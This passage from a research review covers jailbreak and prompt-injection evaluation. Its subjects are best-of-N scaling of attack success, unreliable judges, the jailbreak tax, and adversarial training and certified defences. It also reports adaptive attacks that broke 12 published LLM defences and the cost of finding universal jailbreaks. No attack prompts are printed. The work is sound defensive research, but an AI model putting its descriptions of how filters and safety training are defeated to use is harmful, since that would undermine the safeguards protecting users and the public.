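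*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar law by assuming that each request has its own fixed chance of success. If those chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of requests for which the attack has not yet succeeded after *N* tries shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α) when *N* is large. α is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. For example, if α is 0.3 and 60% of requests remain after 100 tries, about 30% (60% × 10^(−0.3)) would remain after 1,000.

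With 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many tries are allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-changes attack did worse than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

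*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. In Biroli's model, which fits data from five small open models, the exponent increases slowly with *N*. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then be too low for a very persistent attacker, and Hughes and colleagues did underestimate the final rate for the targets that were easiest to break. Another group had reported that growth eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test, because once only a few are left unbroken, the average depends on those few rather than on the full range of difficulty. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its letters, but a smaller test with changed letters gave similar results.

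All these calculations assume that the tries differ. A model that always picks its most probable token normally gives the same answer to the same prompt 100 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting what share of the answers to a typical request were distinct.

### How reliable the judges are

A judge's errors also accumulate with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 99% of requests after 512 tries per request, the limit Limbach and colleagues used in most of their tests.

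*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. Combining the judges did not fix this, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. In one comparison, the random-changes attack had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

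*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reported a much more favourable result. StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% of the answers in one collection and 93.0% in another. A newer judge called JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did slightly better.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two projects chose their answers. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which leaves out the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. Mu's first collection includes refusals. The second doesn't, but only 73 of its 330 answers are real successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right about 85.5% of that collection, yet about 35% of the answers it flagged as successes were failures.

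Schwinn and colleagues studied the kind of answer that an attack collects when it makes thousands of tries and keeps the first flagged answer. Their result is therefore the better guide to attacks that make many tries, and Mu's is the better guide to attacks that make only one.

Judge errors can also make equally safe systems look different. If a target's true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

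(share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of failures flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Suppose the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, and 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones on the second. The measured success rates are then 60% and 46%, although the true rates are equal. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this error.

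### Correcting a rate with human labels

Human labels give an estimate of the judge's precision *p*, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. If the judge flagged *K* answers to a request, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a judge has a precision of 0.5, one flagged answer has a 50% chance of being a real success, and five flagged answers have a 97% chance of including at least one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. This calculation assumes the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads the same kind of answer every time, five flagged answers are hardly better evidence than one.

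Limbach and colleagues used this correction to check Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, their trained attacker. One author labelled 100 flagged answers for each attack and target, or all of them if there were fewer, without knowing which attack or defence was used for each answer. Nobody else labelled the answers, so how often a second person would have agreed is unknown.

The largest discrepancy they report is for Inpainting, the untrained attack they built on, against Circuit Breakers. The StrongREJECT judge gave it a success rate of 36.7%, which is 213% higher than the 11.7% from human labels. This comparison needed no statistical correction because the author labelled all 65 flagged answers.

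The threshold for success can matter even more than the judge. Limbach and colleagues usually use a threshold of 0.8. On one adversarially trained model, PAIR with 512 tries succeeded on 5% of training requests at that threshold and on 68% at 0.5. Their own attacker succeeded on 35–88% of training requests across the eight targets at 0.8, but on at least 98% for every target at 0.5, so the lower threshold hides nearly all the differences between defences.

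### Attackers that learn the judge's errors

Training an attacker on a judge's ratings makes the judge's errors a bigger problem. Suppose the judge gives high ratings to five of an attacker's prompts, but two of them drew harmless answers that were misclassified as harmful. The training algorithm receives only the ratings, so it makes all five prompts more likely. If misclassified answers are easier to elicit than harmful ones, the attacker will increasingly elicit them, and its measured success rate will keep rising.

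Limbach and colleagues chose their judge partly because one other candidate had classified empty answers as successful attacks, and two more gave high ratings to the gibberish that Circuit Breakers produces. Their check with a second judge is weaker evidence than the human labels, since different judges can make the same errors.

An attack that uses search can exploit a judge without any training. Schwinn and colleagues tracked several attacks as they ran and found that people did not consistently rate the answers as more harmful over time. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring.

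### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Even a perfect judge of compliance would not show how much a jailbreak helps its user. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions whose answers are easy to check. They made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions, for example by instructing or training them to, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

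(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of answers right but gets 45% right when jailbroken, not counting refusals, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Attacks that substantially rewrite the prompt, such as PAIR, reduced a Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Putting many example answers in the prompt reduced accuracy very little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax, and the tax was no smaller for larger Llama models.

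In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the text with a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode. Opus lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on content filters.

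None of the 28 jailbreaks needs a language model to write it, so these results don't show whether PAIR's losses have also shrunk. Losses were generally larger on questions that required more reasoning, and a version of Opus without safety training lost 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, which seems right given how little the best attack reduced capability.

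### Checking a reported rate

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Testing more requests does not make a success rate based on one try comparable to one based on 392, just as adding patients would not fix the trial. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own rates may not be comparable across the 12 defences they attacked, because they followed each defence's original test procedure.

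Before relying on a rate, a reader should check:

- What counts as one case. It may be a prompt, a request with many tries, or a request pooled over several attackers and targets, as in the 97.14% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported.
- How many tries each attack had, whether they differed, and whether the total includes queries made while training the attacker.
- How often the plain request succeeds with the same number of tries.
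- Whether answering the requests would really be harmful, and how many there are. With 40 requests, a true rate of 50% can easily come out as 40% or 60%.
- Which judge and threshold the researchers used, and whether the attacker trained or searched against that judge.
- How many flagged answers people checked, with separate error rates for each attack and target.
- Whether anyone tested the answers for accuracy, or only for compliance.

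## Which defences hold against attackers that adapt

A low success rate may also mean that nobody attacked the defence properly. People who invent a defence usually test it with existing attacks, but an attacker who has read their paper can design or tune an attack for that particular defence. This is called an adaptive attack. Researchers who work on image classifiers began to demand tests with adaptive attacks after many defences had been broken, and many who work on language models have had to relearn that such tests are necessary.

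### Adversarial training

The defence for image classifiers that has held up best is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* expresses it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, *L* for the loss and δ for any change within the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch, the program alters the images with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

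The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause. If the loss is small even there, no such change can fool the network on those images. PGD only approximates this maximum, so adversarial training doesn't prove that the network is robust, but the approximation is useful and takes only a few steps. By contrast, when researchers alternated between training a Go program and training its attacker, each new attacker took a huge amount of computation, and nine rounds were not enough to make the program robust.

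Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that even ten steps of PGD make each training step take about nine times as much compute.

A trained network can also replace PGD during training. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator and a classifier together, with the generator adding noise that the classifier had to withstand. The classifier tended to outperform the generator, so they updated the generator five times for each classifier update. They report that this protects against black-box attacks about as well as PGD training does. But the generator uses the same weights for every image, so its attacks are probably weaker than those found by a fresh search for each image.

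### Defences that hid their gradients

Many other defences appeared to stop PGD but only made the gradient useless. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so nearly every slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by running the image through the rounding as usual but computing the slopes as if the rounding had left the pixels alone. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as in the attacks on physical objects.

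Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on them.

### A shared test

AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, made it harder to publish a defence that had been tested only against a badly tuned attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. Three use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it can still work when the gradient is hidden.

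RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. In April 2026 the ranking included these networks:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| First adversarial training with PGD (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
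| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it tests, so it can still overestimate a defence's accuracy. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. One network in its ranking had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding attacks built on the simpler network from which it was made lowered this to 64.20%. Another, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% and would have ranked first, but an attack that accounted for its extra component lowered the figure to 73.10%.

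Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. When exactly the same design had also been tested without adversarial training, the robust version was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 99.5% of images correctly, almost six points more than the most robust one.

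Whether that is a good trade depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If the best ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong and all mistakes do equal harm, the most robust network is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. Few systems face that many attacks, so adversarial training is usually worthwhile only if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes.

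### Whether scale would close the gap

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, but Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of many training runs:

*L* = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

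*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but *E* stays the same. Converted to accuracy, the formula levels off near 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality.

Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. By their estimate, 25,000 top graphics processors would take 3,000 years to do this. A forecast that far beyond the data could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the constants in it.

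The 90% limit may be due more to the test than to the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off at about 90%. In the remaining cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it suggests that a network scoring 100% on this test would give some answers that people consider wrong.

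Scale has helped more on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images. To save computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on larger images with three-step attacks. The network classified 71.0% of attacked images correctly, 11.4 points above the previous record, though the attacks could change each pixel value by only 4 levels. It also scored 13 to 14 points higher than earlier networks against two kinds of change it had not trained on.

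### Guarantees within a radius

All these figures come from attacks that people have tried, and a better attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than a radius *R* can alter that label:

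*R* = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise. *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The formula works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. With 90% of the copies on the near side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. The standard deviation is 0.5, so a move of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 brings the centre to the boundary, where the labels tie.

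The radius measures the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8 levels, the RobustBench budget, gives a total of 1.74. The guarantee in the example covers a change of only about 3 levels to every value. More noise would extend the radius, but only if the classifier could still recognise the noisier pictures. The program also has to classify many copies to estimate the probabilities, and there is a small chance that the estimate is wrong and the guarantee doesn't hold.

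Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on what each layer can output. One such network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of at least 32.24% under attack. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true one. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

No comparable guarantee covers the meaning of text. It would need a measure of distance under which nearby inputs mean the same thing, and counting changed words doesn't provide one. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. A developer could guarantee that changing up to, say, three words won't change a filter's decision, but an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. A jailbreak also has no harmless original from which to measure the distance.

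### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in October 2025. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a standard search that nobody had adapted to the defence. The researchers chose whichever of their attacks seemed most likely to work on each defence. These were a gradient search, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a public competition for human attackers. The automated attacks had these results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the four filters:

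| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Gradient; trained attacker | 96%; 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model to derail harmful answers | Trained attacker | 100% |
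| StruQ | Trains the model on sample injections | Trained attacker | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Trained attacker | Over 80% |
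| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | Search | 76%; 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task, which was about the same as an undefended model's. Against MELON, the search reached 76% without being told how the defence works and 95% once it had the details.

Nasr and colleagues compare the three training defences to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Adversarial training works on images because it computes new attacks throughout training. This is harder for language models because no attack on text is as quick and dependable as PGD.

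Testing with old attacks was especially misleading for GPT-5 Mini. A standard injection never worked on it, with or without an added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without one.

GPT-5 Mini also accounts for most of the exceptions. With defences added, the search succeeded 47–81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness, yet Spotlighting cut the rate on this model from 75% to 47% without making the model less useful. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large across 80 scenarios, though Nasr and colleagues warn that results vary a good deal between searches. They expect a bigger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not run one.

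PIGuard was the most resistant filter, though the search still succeeded 49–71% of the time, depending on the model behind it. PIGuard also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard, so some of the filter's apparent protection may come from blocking too much.

### People against the search

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. The defences hardly seemed to hinder them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The prizes rewarded short attacks, and entrants often resubmitted trimmed versions of an attack that had already worked, so the higher success rate doesn't mean Spotlighting made the model weaker.

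Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Automated search was therefore already about as good as a strong individual in 2025, and coding agents have since begun to invent better search algorithms.

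### Whether the standard is too strict

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, as in cryptography, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. This standard is demanding, since a thief who would gain $100 from an attack won't spend $10,000 on it.

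Attackers with modest resources broke most of these defences. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. Even the increase to 46 hardly hinders an attacker who can automate the queries.

Measuring the computation an attack needs would be more informative than reporting its success rate alone. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attacker needs, and finds that defences that look similar under a fixed number of queries can differ enormously in how much computation it takes to break them. Larger models took much more computation to attack with gradients, but were hardly better protected against ready-made templates, which need little computation. An attacker could also save some computation by developing the attack on a smaller surrogate model. For a single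 model, the computation needed varied up to about fivefold between kinds of harmful request, so an average can hide the kinds for which the model is easier to attack.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that defenders can also benefit from using more computation. Extra computation while a model answers can make it considerably more robust, if its training has prepared it to use the computation that way. Most of the tests used small vision-language models, and the paper cites other work in which longer reasoning increased the risk.

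Defences that don't stop every attack can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, but they still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Their tests also let the attacker fail hundreds of times without losing an account, which a real service might not allow.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A developer can instead assume that some injections will get through and limit what they can do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes of a meeting and email them to a colleague. In a plan-then-execute design, the model lists the steps before it reads any outside material. If the notes contain an instruction to delete files, the assistant won't delete them, because that step isn't in the plan and the plan can no longer change.

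Fixing the steps doesn't protect the data that passes through them. If the assistant looks up the colleague's address in a document that an attacker has edited, it may send the notes to the attacker. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from. Ordinary software, which prompts can't manipulate, checks each action against a policy, such as a rule that confidential notes may go only to addresses the user has supplied.

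Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and two similar designs out of their tests because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. This is the strongest result for any prompt injection defence in their paper, though it follows from the design, not from an experiment. They add that these designs suit a limited range of tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful. An assistant told to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" can't plan its steps in advance, as these designs require, because the right steps depend on what the emails say. A poisoned page can still distort a summary, because writing the summary is part of the plan.

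These designs don't help against jailbreaks that ask for dangerous information. The user is the attacker and the answer is what causes harm, so there is no later action to block. Developers have to rely on safety training, content filters and monitoring, so it matters a lot how long attackers take to break them.

### How long experts need

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart, and experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

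The improvement is uneven. Davies reports that getting a model to help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, presumably because developers have concentrated on biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort.

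Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, has seen a similar trend. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that some open models were jailbroken within minutes in the first contest, in September 2024, and that even the best-protected models usually were within about a day. He says that models have since become substantially more robust and that fewer people now have the skill to attack them, but he gives no current figure in hours. A 2026 figure comes from Anthropic's paid testing of its redesigned content filters, where the only serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

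Other evidence from 2026 is measured in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques and tested four leading models against 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 combinations chosen by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

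| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the last two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost at least $14,000. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The dollar figures exclude the work of collecting the techniques and learning which combine well.

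Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses. They found that two of the four developers had not blocked combinations of well-known techniques, which other developers evidently can block. The results don't show how well Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would resist an adaptive attacker, and the $14,000 figure applies only to an attacker who keeps drawing from the same collection of techniques.
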